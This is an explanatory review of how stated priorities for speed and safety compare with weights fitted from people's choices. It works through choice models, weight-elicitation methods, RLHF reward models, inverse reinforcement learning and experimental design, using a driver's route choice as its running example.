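# Do people's stated priorities for speed and safety predict what they do under time pressure?

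## What is compared: priorities people state and priorities their choices imply

Researchers can ask people how much they care about speed and about safety. They can also offer choices in which the faster option is more dangerous, and work out which priorities would explain what people pick. Psychologists and economists have long used both methods, and developers of AI systems now use them to learn what people want.

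Suppose a driver divides 100 points between two goals, giving 70 to safety and 30 to speed. Later, the driver has to choose between two routes to the same place. The short route takes 4 minutes and carries a 2% chance of a collision, while the long one takes 7 minutes and carries a 0.5% chance. Does the driver's earlier answer predict which route they take, and does it still do so when they have two seconds to decide?

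The 70 and the 30 are stated weights. A stated weight is the importance a person says a goal has, given as a rating, a share of points, a trade-off or a plain description. A fitted weight is the importance a statistical model estimates from the person's choices or moves. Economists make a slightly different distinction. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes the revealed preference approach as observing what people do in real life, and the stated preference approach as asking what they would do in a hypothetical situation. A survey about imaginary routes therefore measures stated preferences, but its weights are fitted weights because they have to be estimated from the answers.

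Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied both stated preferences and choices in 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One copy of a language model received the choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs. Predictions based on the choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for those based on the instructions. The study used lotteries rather than driving decisions and put no one under time pressure, but its design is relevant here because it tests a person's statement and choices against that person's later choices.

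### From weights to a predicted choice

The simplest model that connects weights to choices just adds up the costs. It gives each route a utility, a single number for how good the route is to this driver:

U = −(w_T × time) − (w_S × risk)

Here w_T is the weight on speed and w_S is the weight on safety. The two sum to 1, so the driver's answer becomes w_T = 0.3 and w_S = 0.7. Risk is the expected harm of an action. Every collision in the example is equally bad, so we can use the probability of a collision to measure Risk.

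Minutes and percentage points can't be added, so the model first rescales each goal to its attribute range, the span from its best value to its worst. A weight that someone gives with one range in mind should hold within that range but doesn't carry over to another. The best value scores 0 and the worst scores 1, so if time ranges from 4 to 10 minutes and risk from 0 to 3 percentage points, 10 minutes and 3 percentage points both score 1.

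| Route | Time, scaled | Risk, scaled | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 min, 2%) | 0 | 0.667 | −0.467 |
| Long (7 min, 0.5%) | 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.267 |

The long route is better by 0.2. Under these weights, avoiding one percentage point of collision risk is worth about 4.7 minutes. The long route lowers the risk by 1.5 points, so this driver should accept up to 7 extra minutes for it, and it adds only 3.

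People don't always take the option that comes out ahead. The usual way to allow for this is a rule that turns the difference in utility into a probability:

P(short) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔU))

ΔU is the utility of the short route minus the utility of the long one. For this driver it is −0.2. β is choice consistency, or how reliably a person picks the option that the weights favour. At β = 0 the weights have no influence and the driver takes the short route half the time. That share falls to 45% at β = 1, 27% at β = 5 and about 2% at β = 20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the rule from the economist Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s to methods now used to train AI systems on human preferences.

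What β stands for is less settled than the formula suggests. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey, the person chooses perfectly and only looks erratic because the researcher can't see everything the person sees. Suppose the driver takes the short route every Tuesday because there is a pharmacy on it. The fitted β falls, and the driver hasn't made a single mistake. (These economists write the noise as σ, which is 1/β, and keep the letter β for how much people discount the future, so it is easy to misread one literature after the other.)

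A single β per person may also be too few. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which a robot asks people which of two movements they prefer, uses a separate β for each feature of each question. A β of zero means that the person answered as if the feature weren't there. A driver who reads the travel times but never reaches the collision figures would have a β of zero for those figures.

β and the weights are hard to pull apart, too. The two routes differ by half a range on each goal, so ΔU = 0.5 × (w_T − w_S), and only β times that quantity enters the probability. A driver who takes the short route 27% of the time could have a safety weight of 0.7 and a β of 5, or 0.6 and 10, or 0.9 and 2.5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that a rescaled reward can go with exactly the same behaviour if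 the noise changes scale to match. It takes several pairs of routes, with different exchange rates between minutes and risk, to tell the three drivers apart.

### Two things called time pressure

A decision time limit restricts how long a person may think before choosing. *Risk and Reward Preferences under Time Pressure* (2014) gave people 1, 3 or 5 seconds to make a financial decision. A time cost, by contrast, is whatever a person loses when an action takes longer, such as minutes, points or the chance to meet a deadline. *MotoSafety* (2026) had motorcycle and scooter riders travel to an examination hall three times, once with ample time as a baseline, once within 90% of the baseline time and once within 80% of it. In the 80% condition, riders were also reminded that the hall was about to close. The time limits applied to the whole journey, not to individual decisions along the way.

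Both are called time pressure, and some experiments fall between the two. *When time is money* (1996) examines decisions in which people stand to lose more the longer they deliberate.

Confusing a limit on thinking time with an arrival deadline spoils the comparison between stated and fitted weights. A two-second limit on thinking leaves the routes' times (4 and 7 minutes) and risks unchanged, so any shift in the driver's choices comes from how the driver is choosing. An arrival deadline makes a late route worth less. Suppose the driver has an exam in 5 minutes and arriving late lowers utility by 0.4. The long route now scores −0.667 and the short route scores 0.2 higher, with the weights still at 70 for safety and 30 for speed. A researcher who knows β but leaves the exam out of the model will fit a safety weight of 30 and a speed weight of 70 to the same choices, and wrongly conclude that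 the driver's priorities have reversed.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that when weights are fitted to behaviour, circumstances missing from the model can end up in the estimated goals. For example, a person who seems to like staying at home may have children to look after. An experiment on hurried choice therefore has to include any deadline in its model as a penalty on time, or keep the deadline fixed while varying the time for thinking.

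### From behaviour to a reward

Developers of AI systems face the same estimation problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Nobody knows how to write down that score for most of what people want, so developers estimate it from human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations that people supply for training.

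In a comparison, a person sees two items and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and video games. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to score the clips so that the scores predicted the contractors' picks through the choice rule above. The system then practised to raise its score and produced new clips for people to compare. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents this kind of reward model as the canonical one. The rule often appears without β, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which amounts to setting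 β at 1. If people pick the long route in 73% of comparisons, the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other route. That difference could come from a utility gap of 0.2 and a β of 5, or from a bigger gap and less consistent raters, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the goals behind a sequence of moves. A driver crossing a town makes a choice at every junction, and the value of a turn depends partly on the roads it leads to. A common version of the method starts with a guess at the driver's weights on time and safety, then uses the same noisy choice rule to compute how a driver with those weights would cross the town. It adds up the simulated driver's minutes and risk. If the risk is higher than the real driver's, the algorithm raises the safety weight and tries again, until the totals match. The largest published application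 that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Both methods need a model of how people choose, because behaviour alone doesn't identify a goal. Jeon and colleagues show that comparisons and demonstrations fit one formula, in which the probability that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to people who correct a robot or hit its emergency stop. In a comparison the options are the two clips on the screen, but in a demonstration they are all the routes the driver could have taken, which the researcher has to guess. If the researcher wrongly assumes that a driver knew about a longer, safer route, the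 driver will look indifferent to danger. A newcomer's early choices are also hard to interpret, because they reflect what the person hasn't yet learned. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this by combining the choice rule with an assumption that the person's estimate of the reward gets closer to the truth over time.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that researchers can't infer people's goals from behaviour without such assumptions about how people choose. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They split a person into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns goals into actions, and prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The driver on the long route may want safety and plan well, or may want collisions and plan exactly backwards,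 and would drive the same way in either case. Watching the driver on more roads doesn't settle which is true. They argue that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't either, because the backwards account is about as simple as the sensible one.

In real traffic, the same action can fit many different priorities. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, estimated the weights drivers put on safety and progress from drone recordings of 4,396 encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. They tested three accounts of how drivers reason about each other. Under each account, and for every encounter, they found weights that made the driver's action the best available, so the perfect fit is not evidence for any of the three. Even under a single account, one action can be consistent with a wide range of weights. Based on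 the numbers in their worked example, a driver who waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up could have any safety weight above about 0.39.

Standard methods for training on human feedback assume one fixed value, β, for how noisy the feedback is overall, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make some errors even when one clip is obviously better.

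### Why the two weights may differ

Suppose the driver said 70 and the fitted safety weight comes out at 50. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, faced a question of this kind when they compared how important 1,396 people said qualities such as factuality and safety were in an AI's answers with the ratings that the same people gave to actual answers. They set out several rival explanations for a weak match. With hurry added, the candidates for the driver are these:

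- The driver may have poor self-knowledge, and say 70 in all sincerity without ever having noticed how strongly a few minutes sway the choice.
- The measurement may be poor. Perhaps "safety" meant something other than the chance of a collision to the driver, or the model of choice is wrong.
- The choices may be noisy, or too few for a reliable estimate.
- Circumstances may have changed between the question and the drive. A dry road and an empty car call for different choices from a wet road with a child in the back.
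- The driver's priorities may really have changed, and hurry itself may have changed them.

Several of these can hold at once, and some produce identical numbers. If the driver takes the short route 27% of the time at leisure and 45% of the time with two seconds to decide, the change could come from β dropping from 5 to 1 with the weights unchanged, or from the safety weight falling from 0.70 to 0.54 with β still at 5.

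## Asking people for their weights

A researcher can ask for the driver's weights in six common ways. The table shows what each might produce for one driver, who would accept 4.7 extra minutes to avoid one percentage point of collision risk. As before, time ranges from 4 to 10 minutes and collision risk from 0 to 3 percentage points.

| Way of asking | Possible answer | Safety weight |
|---|---|---|
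| Importance ratings | Safety 10 out of 10, speed 8 | 56 |
| Ranking | Safety first | 75 |
| Dividing 100 points | 70 and 30 | 70 |
| Swing weighting | 100 for the improvement in safety, 43 for the one in speed | 70 |
| Trade-off | 4.7 minutes per percentage point | 70 |
| Free text | "I'd rather be late than hurt" | None |

### Ratings, rankings and points

Importance ratings are the easiest to collect, but people can rate both speed and safety near the top. If most drivers give safety 10 out of 10, this ceiling effect hides differences between them. One might wait five minutes to avoid a percentage point of risk and another only one minute, so their identical safety ratings can't predict which of them takes the shorter, riskier route. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan study a related habit, the tendency to give every goal a similar weight, in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute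 decision-making*.

People also use scales differently. One driver rates safety 10 and speed 8, while another rates them 5 and 4 but may care just as much. The usual fix is to divide each rating by that person's total, which gives both drivers a safety weight of 56%. This corrects for a habit of using high or low numbers, but not for the scale's upper limit, since a driver who wanted to give safety a 20 had to stop at 10. It also assumes that 10 means "1.25 times as important as 8", although nobody told the drivers to use the scale that way.

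Another correction is to subtract each person's average rating and divide by that person's standard deviation. With two goals, this is a mistake because it preserves only which goal the person rated higher. For example, ratings of 10 and 8 become +1 and −1, and so do ratings of 10 and 2.

Ranking asks for nothing but the order. One way to get weights from it is the rank order centroid, which gives the goal in place i out of N a weight of

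w_i = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N)

With two goals, the formula always gives the first 75% of the weight and the second 25%, so a driver for whom speed is a close second gets the same weights as one who barely thinks about it. With five goals, the top one can't get more than 46%. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 307 lung cancer patients about five features of a treatment. The formula gave five-year survival an average weight of 42 to 43%, close to the limit. The same patients' choices between hypothetical treatments implied a weight of 59 to 63%, which is more than the formula can give any of five features.

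Asking people to divide 100 points avoids the ceiling, because every point given to speed has to be taken from safety. In a small follow-up, Veldwijk and colleagues had 14 of their patients divide 100 points among the five features, and the resulting weights were closer to those from the choices than separate ratings were. Fourteen people are too few to rely on, and Veldwijk and colleagues cite earlier studies that found separate ratings more reliable than a fixed pool of points.

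### The range behind the number

A researcher can ask any of these questions without saying how much safety or speed is at stake, but the answer is hard to use without knowing those amounts.

Suppose two drivers both give safety a weight of 70 and time a weight of 30. The first was thinking of risks between 0 and 3 percentage points, so the long route is better by 0.2, as before. The second was thinking of risks between 0 and 15 points, perhaps after a winter on icy roads. The short route's 2% risk then scores 0.133 and the long route's 0.5% scores 0.033. The long route gains 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on safety and loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on time, so the short route is better by 0.08. To this driver, avoiding a percentage point of risk is worth 56 seconds. The two drivers gave the same answer but should take different routes, so a rating without a stated range does not predict this choice.

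In principle, it is easy to convert a weight to a new range. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, multiplies the weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescales. If someone asks the first driver again with a range of 0 to 15 points, the weight for safety should rise from 70 to 350 while the weight for speed stays at 30. After rescaling, the weights should be 92 for safety and 8 for speed.

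People adjust their weights far less than that. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found in two experiments that direct importance ratings were insensitive to the range. Weights from swing weighting and trade-offs changed with the range, but less than they should have. Monat reviews this work and seven other studies, using an index on which 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Fischer's direct ratings score 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. One likely reason is that people asked about "safety" report a general attitude or assume their own range.

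Monat shows how a stated weight can mislead when it ignores the range of the options. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and then compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, a $200 difference gets the full weight of 0.7. The cheapest car wins easily, although it's no better than the others on mileage, performance or style. After adjusting for the narrow price range, the weight should have dropped to about 0.18.

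His remedy is to have people set the best and worst values from their own experience, rather than expect them to adjust their weights to a given range. Their weights then apply to that wider scale. This may not help much, because in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights given for other ranges. For the two routes, it seems simpler to print the range in the question and use the same range in the task.

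### Swings and trade-offs

Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements over specific ranges. The driver imagines the worst case on both goals, a 10-minute trip with a 3% risk, and chooses which one to improve to its best value first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the driver rates the other relative to it. If removing the risk gets 100 points and cutting the trip to 4 minutes gets 43, the shorter trip is worth 43% as much to the driver as removing the risk. Safety's 100 points are 70% of the total of 143, so its weight is 70.

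The ratings still tend to bunch together. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, asked 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about seven features of glucose monitors. Everyone did a swing exercise and a series of choices, in random order. The most important feature weighed 1.4 times as much as the least important one in the swing exercise and 14.9 times as much in the choices. Among the lung cancer patients, survival got 31 to 33% of the weight in the swing ratings, about half the share their choices implied.

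The choices are an imperfect measure of people's weights, because someone who skips the minor features on a crowded screen will look indifferent to them. But bunching would greatly change the prediction for the driver. If the answers were 100 and 90 instead of 100 and 43, the safety weight would be 53, and at a β of 5 the predicted share of short routes would rise from 27% to 47%.

A direct trade-off question asks how many extra minutes the driver would accept to lower the risk by one percentage point. The answer is an exchange rate that applies to the routes without rescaling. The long route takes 3 more minutes and removes 1.5 points of risk, so anyone who answers more than 2 minutes should take it. Multiplying the answer by the risk range and dividing by the time range gives the ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight. An answer of 4.7 minutes gives 4.7 × 3/6 = 2.35, or about 70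 to 30.

It's a hard question, though, and some people will make up a rate on the spot. Fischer found that people gave the most important goal more weight when they made trade-offs than when they used ratings or swing weighting. The index values below 1 also mean that the exchange rate changes with the range, which it shouldn't. And a single rate may not hold at every level of risk, since going from 1% to zero could be worth more to the driver than going from 3% to 2%.

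In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (2001), each participant used five methods, including points, swings and trade-offs, on options the participants had come up with themselves. According to Monat, no method was clearly best. For a task with two goals and known ranges, the trade-off question has the advantage that a researcher can check the answer directly against the routes.

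### Putting it in words

Drivers can also explain in their own words what matters to them. A statement like "I'd rather be late than hurt" doesn't specify how much delay the driver would accept to reduce the risk of injury, so someone has to interpret it to make a prediction. A language model can now do this, and Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment measured how well it works.

Their participants had good reason to write clearly, because the AI agents' choices could determine their bonus. Participants could review their own 13 choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the page. The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of the later choices. The written instructions added 6 points to that, giving the 71% mentioned earlier, and the 13 choices added 9.

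Two informative choices were enough to match the instructions, whether they came from pairs of lotteries that were hard to choose between or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies in how people treat risk. With two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, the agent reached only 68%. A standard economic model with a single fitted parameter for risk aversion and some noise did as well as the language model, at 75%.

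The instructions fell short because of what people wrote, not because words can't convey their priorities. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's averaged 239. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the instructions it wrote did no better than people's.

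Predictions based on choices were more accurate for 46% of participants, predictions based on instructions were more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Both methods were less accurate for people whose choices were less consistent with standard theory, and the drop was larger for instructions. When participants were asked whether the agent based on their choices or the one based on their instructions should choose for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which isn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

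The experiment was about money rather than speed and safety. Unlike the driver, participants could see each lottery's probabilities and payments in print, so they didn't have to guess at a range. They also wrote their instructions after choosing, with the choices in view, which may have made the instructions more accurate than a statement given beforehand.

### Asking before or after

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, showed that a choice can change the weights people state. They had 80 students rate the importance of salary, holidays, office and commute in a future job. After an unrelated task, the students chose between two job offers and rated the same things again. One job had a short commute and a private office, and the other had better pay and holidays. A random draw decided which job was in a fun part of town, and this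 swayed most of the choices. Afterwards, the students generally rated the strong points of their chosen job as more important than before and its weak points as less important, except for salary.

In a second experiment, the students had to delay their decision because a takeover might cancel one of the jobs. Those leaning towards the better-paid job shifted their evaluations before deciding. The early shift wasn't reliable among the others. So if people have seen the options, their answers may not reflect their original evaluations, even when they are asked just before they choose.

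A driver who has just taken the short route may therefore report a safety weight of 50 because of that choice, making the match between statement and behaviour look better than it is. The effect seems to wear off. In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people repeated the same task 6 to 8 weeks later. By then their preferences had returned to near their original levels, and they shifted again to support the second choice.

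Asking first has a different problem because the question can change the behaviour. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect at 0.24 standard deviations, and a review that found larger effects on protective behaviour, such as exercise, than on risky behaviour, such as drinking. The effect may also have occurred in *Maybe I Will Just Send a Quick Text…*, where distracted driving fell between two surveys and the study's safety intervention didn't explain the drop. The researchers suspected the survey questions, but had no comparison group that wasn't asked them.

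The cleanest way to deal with both problems is to ask a random half of the drivers before they see any routes and the other half after they have chosen. If the first group takes the long route more often, asking changed the behaviour. If the second group's weights follow their routes more closely, the choices probably changed the answers. If time allows, leaving a few weeks between the question and the task should weaken both effects, though the effects of a question can last. One study that asked students about their intentions to exercise found 12% more self-reported exercise two months later.

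### Answering in a hurry

Time pressure can distort what people say about themselves as well as what they choose. In *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019) gave 1,500 Americans ten true-or-false statements, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone," to measure how much people describe themselves as better than they probably are. Half had to answer each statement in under 11 seconds, and the other half had to take more than 11.

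The hurried group gave 5.07 flattering answers out of ten on average and the slow group 4.72, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. In a second study with 1,500 new participants, the averages were 4.89 and 4.61, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. Both effects are small. In the first study, 97% of the hurried group kept to the time limit, but only 43% of the slow group waited as long as instructed. Adjusting for this raised the first study's difference from 0.35 to 0.65 of an answer.

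Hurrying seems to cause the difference. In another experiment, people told to answer slowly scored about the same as people given no instructions about time. Hurried answers were also as consistent with each other as slow ones, which they wouldn't have been if people had started clicking at random.

Protzko and colleagues also considered whether people in a hurry act more like the person they believe they are deep down. Participants who saw a person's true self as good gave more flattering answers, but only in the slow group. The researchers concluded that people in a hurry fall back on a habit of looking good to others.

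None of the statements was about speed or safety. But "safety comes first" is the respectable thing for a driver to say, so a hurried questionnaire could well raise the stated safety weight. If the same driver's hurried choices lean towards speed, both effects widen the gap between stated priorities and behaviour, and a researcher who set time limits on both can't tell how much of the gap came from the questionnaire. The question about weights should therefore have no time limit, even when the choices have a two-second one.

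## Building a task in which speed and safety conflict, and estimating weights from the moves

A researcher can test stated weights only against choices in which speed and safety conflict. If the shorter route is also the safer one, almost everyone will take it, whatever their priorities. A few pairs of routes like that help catch people who aren't paying attention, but the researcher can't use them to estimate how much risk someone will accept to save time.

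In the other pairs, the faster route has to be the more dangerous one, and the number of minutes saved per percentage point of added risk has to vary. The original pair, at 2 minutes per point, couldn't separate the drivers with safety weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, because their different levels of choice consistency (β) led them all to take the short route 27% of the time. Suppose that in another pair the long route adds 6 minutes and removes only half a point of risk. The driver with a weight of 0.7 then takes the short route 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the driver with 0.6 and 47% for the driver with 0.9. Adding this pair is enough to tell them apart, provided each driver faces it often enough.

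### What people believe about the risk

The driver also has to know the risks. Suppose the short route carries a 2% chance of a collision but the driver thinks it's 1%, so the long route seems to remove only half a percentage point of risk. At 4.7 minutes per point, that reduction is worth 2.3 minutes, less than the 3 minutes the long route adds. The driver takes the short route 54% of the time, and a researcher who knows β but uses the true 2% will estimate a safety weight of 47 instead of 70.

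Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs about danger change the feedback people give. They asked 211 participants to help plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. Everyone had the same goal, but participants were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. They then compared routes, corrected them, or placed obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again. The instructions changed how likely people thought a slip was, which changed their feedback in all three games. Someone who avoids a safe shortcut because it looks dangerous can therefore seem to prefer longer routes.

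When people choose between two routes, the simplest way to tell them the risks is to print the probabilities. That isn't possible in moving traffic, so the researcher has to ask drivers for their own estimates. Shaheen and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 5, the chance that Elfie would slip on a route along the edge and on one away from it. For drivers, a percentage would be more useful because it can go straight into the model. Shaheen and colleagues also never showed Elfie walking, so people couldn't revise their beliefs after seeing her fall or get through safely. In a game with many rounds, people will revise their beliefs as they play, which is a reason to ask again at the end.

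### Whose values are at stake

Researchers can't expose people to real collisions, so they have to put something else at stake, and points are the easiest substitute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which players cross a series of roads within 30 seconds. Each second left at the end earns 50 points. A collision loses the player 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the colour of the car. Red cars carry the 1,000-point penalty, which equals the points earned for 20 seconds.

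Economists call these induced values, because the experimenter creates them. Take a player who would otherwise finish with 10 seconds left. A collision ends the round, so a player who hits a red car loses the 500-point time bonus as well as the 1,000-point penalty, plus a few points for any road still to cross. Ignoring those few points, each percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected score by 15 points, the same as a delay of 0.3 seconds. Anyone who wants a high score should accept an extra percentage point of risk whenever it saves more than 0.3 seconds. A reckless driver and a cautious one should therefore make the same moves, and if their fitted weights differ, one of them may have understood the scoring better or been quicker with the controls.

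Fitted weights from such a game mostly measure how well people pursue the score. Players' own values may also affect the weights, since the screen reads "YOU DIED" after a collision and a player may dislike that more than losing the points. But we can't tell from the moves alone how much of a player's caution comes from the score and how much comes from their own values.

The rules can also reward speed in ways that aren't written into the score. Players were told to reach the top of the map as quickly as possible. They played 85 to 146 rounds in 40 minutes, so ending a round early, even by crashing, also gave them more rounds in which to earn points. A fixed number of rounds would remove that incentive.

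Paying people for their points gives them a reason to care about the score, but the experimenter still decides how many seconds a collision is worth. Players in the crossing game could earn a bonus of up to about $3.60, in a session that typically paid $11 to $18 in total.

With real delay, by contrast, the experimenter doesn't set the value of time. If the slow route means staying in the laboratory longer, someone with a train to catch will value those minutes more than someone with a free afternoon. Participants have to be free to leave when they finish, since in a session of fixed length nobody loses anything by being slow. If collisions still cost money, the choices show how much each person would pay to save a minute, which is only half of what the comparison needs.

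The safety side of the conflict could come from real discomfort. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave 28 people electric shocks when they responded wrongly to a cue, and sometimes when they responded correctly. They found the strongest shock each person was comfortable tolerating, then used 80% of it. This is considerate, but people who mind pain more get weaker shocks, which shrinks the differences a researcher may want to measure.

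People can also keep avoiding something after the danger has passed. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Higher rewards weakened the avoidance, but it remained surprisingly strong after 324 trials in which nothing unpleasant happened. A model that multiplies a safety weight by the actual probability of harm, which was zero, can't explain this, but a model that uses the probability people had in mind might.

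A promising design for comparing people's own priorities would combine real delay with real discomfort by offering a choice between a short wait with a higher chance of a shock and a long wait with a lower one. Hypothetical routes also let drivers decide how much speed and safety matter to them, but careless choices have no consequences. The question about stated weights has to be about the same stakes as the task, because a person can care deeply about road safety and very little about a red car in a game.

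Points are still useful for checking the method. If a researcher doubles the collision penalty for half the players and those players' fitted safety weights don't rise, either the model is wrong or the players haven't understood the scoring.

### From choices to minutes per percentage point

Suppose the driver faces six pairs of routes 20 times each, in random order. The last column shows the predictions of the model described below.

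| Extra minutes on the long route | Risk removed (points) | Minutes per point | Short route taken, out of 20 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 15 | 14.4 |

The driver's preference switches at about 5 minutes per point, where the short and long routes come out even. A logistic model makes this estimate more precise by using all 120 choices. The researcher codes each choice by two differences, the extra minutes on the long route (Δt) and the percentage points of risk it removes (Δr), and records whether the driver took the short route. The model is the choice rule from before, with one coefficient for each difference:

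P(short) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a × Δt − b × Δr)))

Statistical software finds the values of a and b that make the observed choices most probable. Here a is 0.26 per minute and b is 1.20 per percentage point. Dividing b by a gives 4.6, the number of extra minutes the driver would accept to avoid one percentage point of risk. β multiplies both coefficients, so it cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is therefore better for comparing two people than either coefficient alone, which could be large just because someone chooses consistently.

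To recover the weights, the researcher multiplies each coefficient by its attribute's range. This gives about 1.6 for time (0.26 × 6 minutes) and 3.6 for safety (1.20 × 3 points). Their sum, a little over 5, is β. Safety makes up about 70% of β, so this driver's fitted safety weight matches the stated one.

The match is less precise than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the exchange rate runs from about 3.2 to 7.6 minutes per point, which corresponds to a safety weight between 61 and 79. With only 30 choices in roughly the same proportions, the interval would have no upper limit, because the researcher couldn't rule out that the driver is indifferent to delay. A gap of five or ten points between one person's stated and fitted weights is therefore not evidence that the person lacks self-knowledge.

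One remedy is a hierarchical model, which Mahajan and colleagues used for their data. It estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. This makes the estimates more stable but also makes people look more alike than they are, so it is harder to tell whether those with higher stated weights also have higher fitted ones.

The model may also need a constant for habits unrelated to time or risk, such as a tendency to press the left button. In the experiment with shocks, most people tended to approach the cue, whatever it was. Adding a constant for this tendency improved the fit more than any other change Mahajan and colleagues made to their basic learning model.

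Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should test the whole procedure on simulated players with known weights and a known β, having them choose from the six pairs by the same rule and then fitting the model to their choices. If players with safety weights of 60 and 80 often come back in the wrong order, the task needs more choices or better pairs. Including some players who don't follow this rule, such as players who ignore the risk figures or choose at random, would show what weights the model assigns them. Recovering the known weights shows that the method would work if people chose as the model assumes, but it can't show whether real people choose that way.

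### Sequences of moves

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this procedure to sequences of moves. To score a move, the model adds its immediate costs to the value of what comes next:

Q(move) = −(w_T × time now) − (w_S × risk now) + V(next position)

The researcher computes V, the value of continuing from the next position, by working backwards from the destination. Q then replaces utility in the choice rule, and the best-fitting weights are those that make the whole sequence of moves most probable.

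Counting every move as a separate choice exaggerates how much data there is. The crossing game checks the keyboard every tenth of a second, but someone who holds down the "up" key to cross a road has probably made only one decision. Computing the uncertainty from whole rounds is therefore safer.

A harder problem is that V depends on how far ahead the person looks. Suppose the short route saves 3 minutes on its first street, but all 1.5 points of its extra risk come on the second. A driver with a safety weight of 70 who looks only one street ahead sees the time saved but not the extra risk. At a β of 5, this driver takes the short route 68% of the time. So does a driver with a safety weight of 35 who looks at both streets. A researcher who assumes that everyone plans the whole trip will estimate a safety weight of 35 for both drivers.

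Moving the danger to the first street distinguishes the two drivers, because the short-sighted one now notices it and takes the short route only 27% of the time, while the other still takes it 68% of the time. So a task with sequences of moves should vary where the danger lies as well as how large it is. But this works only if each driver looks equally far ahead on both roads. If the short-sighted driver's foresight changes between roads, the choices might have a different explanation.

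### The same moves, different goals

Varying the roads still can't rule out the driver who wants collisions and plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann give three very simple accounts that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to a pedestrian who waits for a red car to pass and then runs across, the accounts are:

- The pedestrian wants nothing and is just carrying out a fixed routine.
- The pedestrian's only goal at each moment is to do whatever they in fact do, first waiting and then running.
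- The pedestrian hates each of these moves and always picks the one they hate most.

None of these accounts describes a person usefully, but no observation contradicts them. The logistic model allows a version of the third account, because multiplying β and both weights by −1 doesn't change the predicted choices. Researchers avoid this by assuming, without evidence from the choices, that β is positive.

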